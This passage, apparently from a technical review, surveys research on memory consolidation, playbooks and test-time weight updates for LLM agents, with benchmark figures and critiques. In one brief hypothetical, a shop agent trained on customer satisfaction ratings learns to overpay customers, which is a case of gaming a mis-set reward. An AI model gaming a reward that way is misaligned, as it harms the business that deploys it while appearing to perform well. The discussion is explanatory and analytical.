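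According to the study's abstract, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles with streamed consolidation, but according to the body, its success rate fell from 100% to 54%. The body's figure fits 10 out of 19 puzzles solved, so the abstract seems to have confused failures with successes. Over ten repeats, the average success rate was 55.8% with streamed consolidation and 70.0% with one-pass consolidation. One-pass consolidation therefore also did harm, and the gap between the two schedules was smaller than the first run suggested.

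Some of the fall from 100% probably comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They also tested all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. Its average on these was 58.5% without memory. The average would have been at least 79% if it had solved the original 19 every time, so it must have solved some of those 19 by chance. On the larger set, which gives a fairer estimate of the damage, the success rate fell to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten tries.

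### Which part of the rewriting does the damage

In a longer test, GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after each of 400 puzzles. The researchers varied what the model could see and change during an update, then tested it on other puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Puzzles solved afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the existing ones visible | 50.0% |
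| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the existing ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation: original solutions kept | 76.6% |

Forbidding the model from rewriting lessons in place gained only 6.8 points, while hiding the existing lessons from it gained another 20. These figures don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that rewriting in place is the most damaging step. A model that reads a flawed lesson seems to write more flawed ones, even if it can't edit the original. Hiding old lessons isn't a practical fix, though. With eight puzzles per update it no longer helped, and the store filled with duplicates until it no longer fit in the context.

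The ordinary rewriting system did better when it updated less often, reaching 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with irrelevant puzzles lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points, so a long context doesn't explain the losses.

### Household tasks and online shopping

The researchers found a similar rise and fall on ALFWorld, the household tasks on which Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion. GPT-5-nano rewrote a store of lessons 200 times, using six new episodes each time, and three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model used the lessons on 48 test tasks. The two smaller models each solved 15 tasks without memory and 35 after 20 rewrites. After 200 rewrites, they solved 15 and 16.

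The largest model solved 19 tasks without memory. Its best result was 41, with the ten starting lessons written by the much stronger GPT-5.4, but it solved only 22 by the end, after GPT-5-nano had repeatedly rewritten the lessons. GPT-5-nano is small, and a better model might have done less damage. In a related run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one in a single update, and the three Qwen models immediately solved 6, 10 and 13 fewer tasks.

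Agent Workflow Memory turns an agent's successful runs into reusable routines. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average score fell from 0.64 with routines drawn from 8 examples to 0.20 with routines drawn from 128.

The researchers traced part of the damage to one of the eight routines in the store, which told the agent to go to the next page of results if it saw no suitable product but didn't explain what counted as suitable or when to stop. With this routine, GPT-5.4 mini went to the next page 421 times over 50 shopping tasks and completed 7 of them perfectly. When the researchers removed it and changed nothing else, the agent went to the next page 181 times and completed 14 tasks perfectly.

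### Agents that manage their own memory

A more capable agent might avoid these mistakes if it could decide what to keep. In a test of this idea, four newer models ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, where they could inspect, revise and delete their memories. The table shows how many of 50 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Steps before best score | After 400 steps |
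| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 32 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 64 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 64 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 128 | 9 |

All four models' scores rose and then fell, but comparing each model's best score with its last exaggerates this pattern, because the best of several scores will usually be higher than the last even if the memory isn't getting worse. GPT-5.5 rose by only one puzzle, and Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory. The drops of 11 puzzles for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to chance.

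### Grouping unlike cases

The researchers identify three faults in the lessons. The first arises when a model combines episodes that only look alike. For example, a refund tool might reject one refund because the agent hasn't run the policy check, and another because the customer's card has expired. A model that consolidates the two might write "If the tool rejects a refund, run the policy check and try again." The next time a card has expired, the agent will repeat the check and the refund call, and the refund will fail again.

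GPT-5.4 could tell the six puzzle types apart if it had time. When it was free to keep episodes unchanged, it collected examples of all six only after seeing 568 puzzles. It often merged different types when it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles.

In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles of mixed types ten times and ended up with a single lesson, about objects inside a frame. It then tried a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Its program worked on all ten test grids when it had no memory, but with the lesson it looked for a frame and got all ten wrong.

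Grouping trajectories by structure before drawing skills from them may help. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a system that does this, and reports that later learning harmed earlier skills in far fewer cases.

### Losing the conditions

The second fault is that a lesson loses the details that made it true. The refund tool requires a policy check from the same session. Over several rewrites, "Run the policy check in the current session before refunding" could become "Run the policy check before refunding", and then "Make sure refunds have a policy check". The agent might then find last week's check in the customer's record, decide it is enough, and have its refund rejected again.

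After 20 rewrites, the store for ALFWorld included the useful detail that an agent can cool or clean an object while holding it, without first putting it into the fridge or sink. After 200 rewrites, that detail was gone, and 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light the target with a desk lamp, which was relevant to only 8 of the 48 test tasks.

ExpeL's voting system can hide this kind of decay because a lesson's score rises whenever the model edits it. In the researchers' run, the top lesson started as specific advice about tasks that involve examining one object with another. After 200 rounds it amounted to "choose actions that help with the current goal", which any agent would do anyway. Its score had risen from 28 to 99, mostly from votes for earlier wording that had since been replaced.

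Facts can lose their conditions in the same way. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation, and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they had happened or were only planned. In one case, a person's plan was recorded as something she was already doing. For the shop, "$60 refund agreed, pending photo" might become "$60 refunded", and the agent would refuse to pay. In the paper's tests on three models, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, almost as much as deleting a memory that the question required.

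### Overfitting to a narrow stream

A lesson can also become too specific. If the shop sells a faulty batch of coffee machines, the agent may spend a week agreeing on $60 refunds for cracked water tanks. A model consolidating that week's work could write, "For damage on arrival, run the policy check and refund $60." That rule would have been right all week, but it would refund too much for a $25 kettle.

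When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles of one type, its lessons kept working on exact repeats of those puzzles but failed on simple variations. A developer who tests the memory only on requests the agent has already handled will therefore miss this fault.

### The case for keeping the episodes

All three faults are hard to correct once the original episodes are gone. Nobody can tell from "Make sure refunds have a policy check" that it once referred to the current session, but the record of Monday's refund still shows which call failed and what fixed it. The researchers argue that agents should keep episodes as evidence and consolidate them only selectively. On the puzzles, episodes accounted for nearly all of GPT-5.4's improvement when it had both episodes and lessons, and lessons alone did no better than no memory.

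Storing past episodes also worked well on ALFWorld. GPT-5.4 mini solved 51.6% of the tasks without memory, 57.1% to 75.3% with three systems that consolidate memories, and 91.1% with a store of past episodes. A model had already turned each stored episode into a description, a cleaned-up list of steps and some advice. The comparison therefore supports writing up each episode once and not revising it, which is slightly different from keeping raw transcripts.

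*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that writes up to three lessons from each run and never edits them. It links each lesson to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task and is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

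They measured benefit and harm separately. *B* is the usual result on a task over three runs without memory, *M* is the result with memory, and 1 means success:

$$\text{Gain} = P(M = 1 \mid B = 0)$$

$$\text{Regression} = P(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

A memory that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged, but separate rates for fixed and broken tasks show both effects. The rate of broken tasks has to be compared with that of an agent without memory, because agents sometimes fail tasks they usually solve. In these tests, an agent without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when it tried them again. The rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace.

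The average score across eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and links to their sources. So most of the gain came from short lessons that no model had rewritten, which suggests that distilling experience is much less harmful than repeatedly consolidating it. The links added less, and looking up sources can't explain all of that gain, since the agent also beat the lessons-only version in runs where it opened no sources. Lee and colleagues built each memory once, before testing, so they didn't test how it would perform after months of new lessons.

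### Why raw histories are not enough

Keeping every episode soon becomes impractical. The coding trajectories in *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) are 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long, so about ten would fill a million-token context.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a single relevant trajectory helps, using 99 software bugs, each paired with a related bug that an agent had already fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed an average of 24.9% without memory over three runs. When it received the full trajectory of the related fix, it fixed 24.2% and used 70% more tokens, weighted by price. With a structured note of about 270 tokens, and the raw edits supplied briefly if a test failed, it fixed 27.6% and costs fell by 17%, though the gain in fixes was not statistically significant. The agent mentioned 69% of the file and function names in the short note, compared with 27% of those in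 the full trajectory.

Raw histories also transfer poorly to different kinds of work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on each of six benchmarks, using memories from the other five. GPT-5 mini's average score was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with past commands and their results, and 56.0% with general insights. On Terminal-Bench, the commands lowered its score from 31.5% to 27.0%, while insights raised it to 36.0%. The memories mostly passed on working habits, such as inspecting files before editing them and checking the result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that raw histories mainly hurt performance on tasks the agent couldn't already solve.

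These results conflict less with the consolidation study than they appear to. New ARC-AGI Stream puzzles use the same few rules as the old ones, and the stored solutions are short, so copying them works well. Similarly, a record of refunding one coffee machine helps an agent refund the next, but is less useful for handling a stolen parcel. In the studies where short text beat raw history, a model wrote that text from a single run and did not rewrite it afterwards.

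### How much guidance a model can use

Even accurate lessons don't help an agent that receives more of them than it can handle. Jayaram and colleagues tested this with the system that IBM uses in its products. After each training task, the agent's own model writes one to three lessons. It then merges two lessons only if following one would amount to following the other, and the merged guideline records how many lessons it combines. DeepSeek-V3.2's 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

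The guidelines were tested on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, with the number of guidelines in brackets.

| Model | No memory | All guidelines | Best set tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 (207) | 95.2 (207) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | not tested | 94.6 (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72) | 87.5 (72) |
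| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 (191) | 89.3 (191) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 (87) | 64.6 (87) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 (199) | 55.4 (about 29) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as it received more guidelines. When it condensed its lessons into 12 rules, it completed only 82.7% of the tasks, so most of the benefit came from advice that had come up just once. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 guidelines. Of these, 24 were the same for every task, each supported by at least three lessons, and the rest came from tasks similar to the current one.

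Jayaram and colleagues conclude that strong models can use all the guidelines while weak ones need a selection. The evidence about weak models is thin. It comes from one model and a difference of seven tasks, when they treat differences below about five as noise, and they chose the best set using the test tasks. They also suggest that Gemma-4-31B was too weak to apply its guidelines, but it started well ahead of gpt-oss-120b, which gained the most, so raw ability isn't the only thing that matters.

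In a bug-fixing test by Chen and colleagues, however, the two strongest of five models did worse with every kind of memory, by 2.0 to 9.1 points, though each model was run only once. The type of task may explain the disagreement. AppWorld's apps have quirks that even a strong model has to discover, like the refund tool's hidden requirement. A strong model can usually work out a bug from the code, and notes about other bugs may distract it.

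A guideline's count shows how often agents reached the same conclusion, but not whether that conclusion was right. One widely supported guideline told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the guideline by hand because their system can't detect that a lesson is wrong or out of date. They write that they wouldn't run such a memory unattended without a way to detect such lessons.

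## Test-time learning: what is updated, and from what feedback

An agent that keeps recording lessons during live work is learning at test time, even though its weights never change. Some papers use "test-time learning" more narrowly, to mean retraining the model, and others use it for learning that lasts only until the program clears the context.

### Four uses of the term

| What changes | Refund example | How long it lasts |
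| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing outside the current context | The agent reads ten past refunds and infers that a policy check comes first | Until the program clears the context |
| Stored text, between tasks | The agent adds "Run the policy check first" to a file it reads at every task | Until someone edits the file |
| Instructions, between attempts at one task | A refund fails in a simulated shop, a second model rewrites the agent's instructions, and the agent tries again | For the remaining attempts |
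| Weights | A training program makes attempts that start with the policy check more likely | Until a reset or further training |

Researchers usually call the use in the top row in-context learning, and MemoryAgentBench calls it "test-time learning". An agent that learns this way has to read the examples again the next time it needs them.

In the other three rows, something outlasts the context. They share a general form:

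$$S_{t+1} = U(S_t,\; \tau_t,\; f_t), \qquad S_t = (c_t,\; M_t,\; \theta_t)$$

*S* is everything the agent carries from one task to the next, namely its standing instructions *c*, memory *M* and weights θ. After task *t*, the update *U* revises some part of *S* using the trajectory τ and the feedback *f*. Du's update operation is similar but changes only the memory. An agent learns at test time if *U* changes *S* in response to tasks the agent meets in use and the change affects what the agent does later. When the agent attempts a single task repeatedly, *t* counts the attempts.

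*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition of test-time learning. Every task must both supply experience and count toward the agent's score, what the agent learns must persist through the whole task stream, and the agent may learn only from its own attempts and the environment's feedback. These conditions make experiments fair, but the last is stricter than a business needs, because a business wouldn't mind if a stronger model wrote its agent's lessons.

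### ACE: a playbook that grows between tasks

*Agentic Context Engineering* presents ACE, which keeps the agent's lessons in a "playbook" of short, numbered entries. It assigns three roles, which can all go to the same model:

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context.
2. The Reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, and works out what to learn from them.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries, which an ordinary program adds to the playbook.

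Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) gives an example from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The entry was an instruction to take identifiers, such as track numbers, from earlier tool results and never assume them. It had 166 helpful marks and no harmful ones.

To avoid context collapse, ACE adds entries to its playbook instead of rewriting it. In one run of an older system, a single rewrite cut the store from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no store.

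On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.5 without access to correct answers, but the agent started with a playbook that ACE had already built on training tasks. Starting with an empty playbook, it reached 56.1, which is the better measure of what it learned during use.

The counters don't remove bad advice by themselves. The design includes a step that merges near-duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the public code only appended entries, and the paper's experiments had to cap the playbook at 100 entries. The version in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* merged duplicates but never deleted a lesson. The acting model was given the lessons without their counters, so a lesson marked harmful fifty times would be presented the same way as one marked helpful fifty times.

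### Meta-TTL: learning how to write guidance

Reflexion uses a fixed, human-written prompt to tell the model how to reflect. In *META-TTL*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for a better prompt. An actor attempts the task, and a meta-agent reads all the attempts so far and rewrites the actor's instructions before the next attempt. The program resets the task between attempts.

The meta-agent follows its own instructions, the meta-prompt, which the search improves before the system goes into use. In each round, a model reads a full series of attempts and proposes a new meta-prompt. The search keeps the proposal if it leads to better series, on average, on a separate set of tasks. After the search, the meta-prompt stays fixed and only the actor's instructions change.

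Lou and colleagues score a series of *K* attempts so that later ones count more:

$$\text{W-AUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, J_k}{J_{\max} \sum_{k=1}^{K} k}$$

*J* is the score on attempt *k*, and the maximum possible score is in the denominator. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds gets 3/6 = 0.5, while one that succeeds and then fails twice gets 1/6.

The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash as the actor on a customer-service domain and three text adventures that the search had not used.

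| Method | Telecom support | Text adventures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed instructions | 0.272 | 0.228 |
| Reflexion | 0.525 | 0.241 |
| Meta-agent with the starting meta-prompt | 0.433 | 0.286 |
| Meta-agent with the learned meta-prompt | 0.583 | 0.414 |

The learned meta-prompt performs clearly better than the one it started from, so the skill of writing guidance carries over to new domains. In telecom, though, it is only modestly better than Reflexion. One of its strategies is to consider whether the actor is ignoring the guidance before repeating the same advice. This might help an agent that keeps calling the refund tool too early despite a note about the policy check.

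### Updating the weights

A common way to train an agent from its own attempts is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Mirtaheri and colleagues test during use. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, a program gives each a reward *r*, and each attempt's advantage *A* is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

Training then makes the words and tool calls in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a refund agent makes four attempts in a simulated shop, and only the two that begin by checking the refund policy succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

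The program usually keeps the original model's weights fixed and changes an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. This takes much less computation than changing every weight.

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and they scored these attempts before it learned from them. They compared GRPO with a very simple memory that places past successful attempts in the context, at most one per task, until the allotted space runs out. They also tested self-distillation, which shows the model a successful attempt or the feedback, then trains it to behave the same way without seeing either. The figures are percentages of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five task orders.

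| What the agent carries forward | Software issues | File apps | Simulated lab | Database queries | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past successes in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past successes and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

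Text gave most of the improvement, without any training. Adding GRPO raised the average by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on the file apps. The two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, but GRPO also added between 1.1 and 6.3 points with the three other tested ways of choosing past attempts, so it probably helps a little.

Like Reflexion, the method needs tasks that the agent can repeat, so a shop would have to build a realistic simulation.

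### Hard cases

**A store that only grows.** If *U* only adds each new trajectory to the store and never revises anything, it still counts as test-time learning by the definition above, provided the agent later uses what it stored. The memory of past successes in the last experiment works this way, and it gave the largest gain of any single method, on tasks the agent had not seen before. The case for calling this learning is weaker when the store only returns facts, such as the $60. An agent that looks up the agreed amount knows more about one customer but is no better at handling refunds.

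**Weights trained before use.** *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) trains a memory module to predict how an attempt will go wrong. The agent first works through training tasks, saving the failures it later repaired and those it never solved. A model reads one failure of each kind from similar tasks and writes predictions, which become the module's training data. In use, the module reads a new pair of failures and warns the agent before its first attempt. For a refund, it might warn that the tool could reject a call made before the policy check.

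The weights of CoMem's module were learned from experience but don't change in use, so the module doesn't count as test-time learning. CoMem's bank of solved tasks does count, because it grows during the test. The published results partly separate the effects of the two. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B scored 80.4% with Reflexion, 85.3% with a rival system that has a similar growing bank, and 95.3% with CoMem. Most of CoMem's advantage over Reflexion therefore seems to come from what the module learned beforehand. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, CoMem scored 78.6%, below the 80.6% of another system with a trained memory.

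**A controller that learns which memory to use.** An agent can also learn whether to consult its memory at all. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, built a controller called OMCE that chooses among four options before each task: no memory, past episodes, existing guidance, or new guidance distilled from past episodes on the spot. It describes the search results with a vector *x* of nine numbers, which cover how similar and how reliable the memories are and how mixed their outcomes were. Each option *a* has its own weights *w*, which give a predicted reward:

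$$\hat{r}_a = x \cdot w_a$$

The controller usually takes the option with the highest predicted reward but sometimes tries one it has seldom used. After the task, it uses the actual reward to update the chosen option's weights, giving older evidence less influence. These weights belong to a tiny separate model. The language model's own weights stay fixed, but this is still test-time learning because the controller's choices improve with use.

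With GPT-5.2 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, OMCE raised first-attempt success from 52.8% to 67.4%. It had the highest first-attempt score in 11 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers stopped updating the controller halfway but let the memory keep growing, success fell by 0.6 to 5.5 points, which suggests that continued learning matters on some benchmarks. Using both kinds of memory for every task was sometimes worse than using none, as on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, where success was 48.8% with both and 52.8% without memory.

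**Weights that reset after each task.** *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updates an adapter every five steps while an agent works on a task, then discards it. The update trains the model to predict text from the current trajectory, such as its own latest reasoning, without any reward. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) similarly updates some of a model's weights as it reads a long text. If the program discards these changes, the agent keeps nothing from them for the next task, so they work more like the within-task reminders described earlier than like memory of past tasks.

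### Where the feedback comes from

The update *U* can only be as good as the feedback *f*. Three kinds are common.

| Feedback | What it could catch in the refund case | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | Any amount other than $60 | Nothing, if someone supplies the right answer |
| Program checks | A refund without a policy check | A wrong amount that the policy allows |
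| The model's own judgment | An amount that contradicts the conversation | Any mistake the model also makes as a judge |

A deployed agent is rarely given the correct answers, so program checks are a more realistic source of feedback. ACE's gain on AppWorld relied on signals such as whether the agent's code ran. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* found that ACE produced different playbooks depending on whether the Reflector saw the result of every test or only whether the task had passed.

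Without either kind of feedback, learning can make a model perform worse. In the FiNER benchmark, a model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 types. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no playbook, 76.7% when ACE learned from correct answers, and 67.3% when ACE learned without them. But on a set of financial calculations, ACE raised the score from 67.5% to 76.5% with correct answers and to 78.5% without them. A model may be better at spotting its own calculation errors than its labeling errors.

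Another substitute for correct answers is a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) tested this method, among others, on eight kinds of question. When used for all eight, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 25.6% to 33.5%, with gains in logic games, medicine and mathematics but a small loss in coding. A vote helps when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If most attempts wrongly refund the coffee machine's full price of $180, training on the vote will make that mistake even more likely.

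Even when feedback is reliable, the result depends on how the update uses it. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, GRPO and self-distillation learned from the same environments and graders, but GRPO raised the average by 8.2 points while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. Self-distillation depends on how well the model interprets the feedback. GRPO avoids this by using the reward directly, but errors in the reward then directly affect the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, the family that includes GRPO, was the most effective method for replacing outdated facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

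An agent trained on a shop's customer satisfaction ratings would probably learn to overpay customers, because those who receive too much money seldom complain. Satisfaction would still be the most tempting reward for a shop to use because it is easy to collect.

### Why a wrong update is harder to undo in weights

If ACE learned from those ratings, the playbook might contain the entry "Refund the full price when the customer is upset." A manager could find this entry, see that it is wrong and delete it. *Agentic Context Engineering* notes that readable entries also let people remove information for privacy or legal reasons.

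Nobody could edit the weights this way, because the same lesson would be spread over many numbers that also affect other behaviour. Subtracting the bad update later doesn't restore the model either. Each update takes a small step, of size η, in a direction *g* that depends on the current weights. After two tasks, the weights are:

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g(\theta_0, \tau_0, f_0) - \eta\, g(\theta_1, \tau_1, f_1)$$

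If the feedback on the first task was wrong, the program could reverse the first update, but the error would still affect the second update, which the program calculated from the altered weights θ₁ and a trajectory produced with them. To undo the error completely, the shop would have to restore θ₀ and redo all the agent's later learning.

This loop can cause harm within a single task. Wang and colleagues found that a stuck agent produces repetitive text, and training on that text makes it more likely to stay stuck. They address this by giving repeated phrases less weight. If a phrase has already appeared three times in earlier updates, its words count a quarter as much as new ones. Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.7% of the ALFWorld household tasks without updates, 53.1% with plain updates on its own reasoning, and 55.7% when repeated phrases were given less weight.

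Separate adapters make mistakes easier to contain, because the program can stop loading a harmful adapter and the original model is still intact. The shop would still need to notice the harm and work out which adapter caused it. Lu and Kankanhalli store each update as its own adapter, with a description, and train a model to decide when to create an adapter, reuse one or answer without any. This raised the overall score from 25.6% to 51.0%. By contrast, a method that always trained on the material in the question cut the mathematics score from 52.6% to about 16%.

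Bad text can also be hard to remove. If the agent wrote other lessons while following a wrong one, those lessons stay in the playbook after the original is deleted, though a person can at least search for them.

### What weight updates might reach that text cannot

Written advice works only if the model follows it at the right moment. Training can change how likely the model is to take an action, which could help with weak planning. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents with past attempts in their context needed fewer lookups but also began to skip useful checks. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted queries without running them first. With GRPO training added, the agents still needed few lookups in the other environments but went back to testing their database queries, a habit the refund agent lacked on Monday.

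The study doesn't show that these checks caused the higher scores, or that only training could have restored them. An obvious comparison would be to add the sentence "Always test your query before submitting it" to the agent's instructions. The experiments on tool graphs showed that a short instruction can work surprisingly well.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by giving an agent the same information as text in its context and through training. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 49.3% of the tasks when it read summaries of its progress in the context, and 54.3% when the program trained an adapter on them. Reading the summaries was no better than having none, perhaps because the agent also had to attend to the rest of a long context. This is one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that putting the right information in the context can fail to help an agent.

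Weight updates might also supply a missing skill. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) even claims that they can correct misconceptions that no number of attempts with fixed weights can correct. In the most striking example, from tests by Lu and Kankanhalli, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the grid puzzles directly but 38% when it could train and reuse adapters. However, they deliberately chose questions most of which benefited from training, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much training would help in ordinary work.

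The smallest model that Wang and colleagues tested, however, solved 1.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, and none of their updates raised this above 5.5%. They conclude that their method mainly preserves abilities the model already has. A few attempts may also provide too little to learn from. In Lou and colleagues' tests on the three unseen text adventures, GRPO raised a small model's score only from 0.094 to 0.114, while rewriting its instructions with the learned meta-prompt raised it to 0.201.

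Text and training may work best together, because text can produce the first success that training needs. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) found that adapting the prompt and the weights together beat every version of reinforcement learning tested over three successive tasks. If a refund agent never runs the policy check, all its attempts fail and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. One written sentence could get the agent to run the check occasionally, and training could then get it to do so consistently.

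## Whether agents improve over a stream of tasks

An agent can fill a playbook or retrain its weights without getting better at its work. Most benchmarks can't reveal this because they clear whatever the agent has stored before each new task. If a refund agent handles 60 of 100 requests correctly under those conditions, the score measures how well it performs without anything learned from earlier requests.

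In a task stream, the agent keeps its memory from one task to the next. A rising or falling score alone doesn't show whether the agent is learning, because later tasks may be easier or harder. Suppose the refund agent gets 80% of Monday's requests right and 50% of Friday's, while the same agent without memory gets 75% and 35%. Friday's requests were harder, but the benefit of memory grew from 5 points to 15.

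Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, call this difference the evolution gain:

$$\Delta = \text{Score}(m, Q, S) - \text{Score}(m, Q, \varnothing)$$

The model *m* works through the same stream *Q* twice, once with the state *S* it accumulates and once with the state emptied before every task. A negative gain means the agent performed worse with its accumulated state than without it. *Memory as Belief* (2026) reports the gain separately for successive stages of a stream because difficulty varies between them. It finds that some memory systems fall below the no-memory baseline at certain stages.

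A comparison between agents with and without memory is fair only if both get the same number of attempts. *Hippo* (2026) finds that retrying raises the chance of success even without memory, and proposes plain retries as a baseline for any system that makes several attempts per task.

### Evo-Memory: streams with known outcomes

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing datasets into streams of tasks. Some streams consist of separate questions, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the choice of software tools. The others are interactive, with 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 112 grid-navigation tasks, 90 simulated science experiments and 60 planning puzzles. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and updates its memory.

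Wei and colleagues compared more than ten designs. ExpRAG, a deliberately simple one, stores each task with the agent's solution and the outcome, retrieves the four most similar records for a new task, and never rewrites its records. They also built ReMem, in which the agent can discard unhelpful records and reason about the rest before it acts. The table gives average success rates on the interactive tasks, in percent. It includes ReAct, a standard agent loop that alternates reasoning and action and keeps nothing between tasks.

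| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic baseline | 27 | 24 |
| ReAct | 32 | 57 |
| A-Mem | 31 | 47 |
| Mem0 | 31 | 50 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 30 | 49 |
| ExpRAG | 46 | 63 |
| ReMem | 50 | 78 |

The gain depends heavily on the baseline. With Claude, ExpRAG gains 39 points over the basic baseline but only 6 over ReAct. A-Mem, Mem0 and Agent Workflow Memory improve on the basic baseline, but none beats ReAct with either model. These systems may also have prompted the model differently from ReAct, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of memory. It does suggest that a simple store of past cases is hard to beat when the tasks resemble each other and the agent knows which attempts worked.

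The gains were smaller on the separate questions, where ReMem raised the average score from 59% to 65% with Gemini and from 54% to 58% with Claude.

ReMem tended to help more on datasets whose tasks were more alike. The correlation between task similarity and improvement was 0.717 with Gemini and 0.563 with Claude, although with so few datasets the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. ReMem helped more on the household tasks and planning puzzles, which reuse the same few actions, than on the mathematics and science questions.

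Wei and colleagues also varied the order of the household and science tasks. ExpRAG solved 57% of them when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard tasks came first. ReMem solved 77% and 81%, respectively. The researchers suggest that solutions to hard tasks are more useful later on.

The effect of storing failures alongside successes depended on the model. On the household tasks, ExpRAG's success rate fell from 59% to 25% with Gemini but rose slightly with Claude, from 74% to 76%. ReMem's success rate with Gemini also fell, from 66% to 57%, although Wei and colleagues describe ReMem as robust to stored failures. Showing a model the raw record of a failed attempt is risky if the model tends to copy what it reads.

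### The order of the tasks

Benchmarks often list their tasks roughly from easy to hard, probably because their writers began with simple ones. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this order helps. They ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on web-browsing tasks with GPT-5 mini, three times in the usual order and also in two shuffled orders. The model that wrote the memories was given the true outcome of each attempt.

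On WebArena, the agent solved 54.8% of the tasks without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank in the usual task order, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When the tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the baseline.

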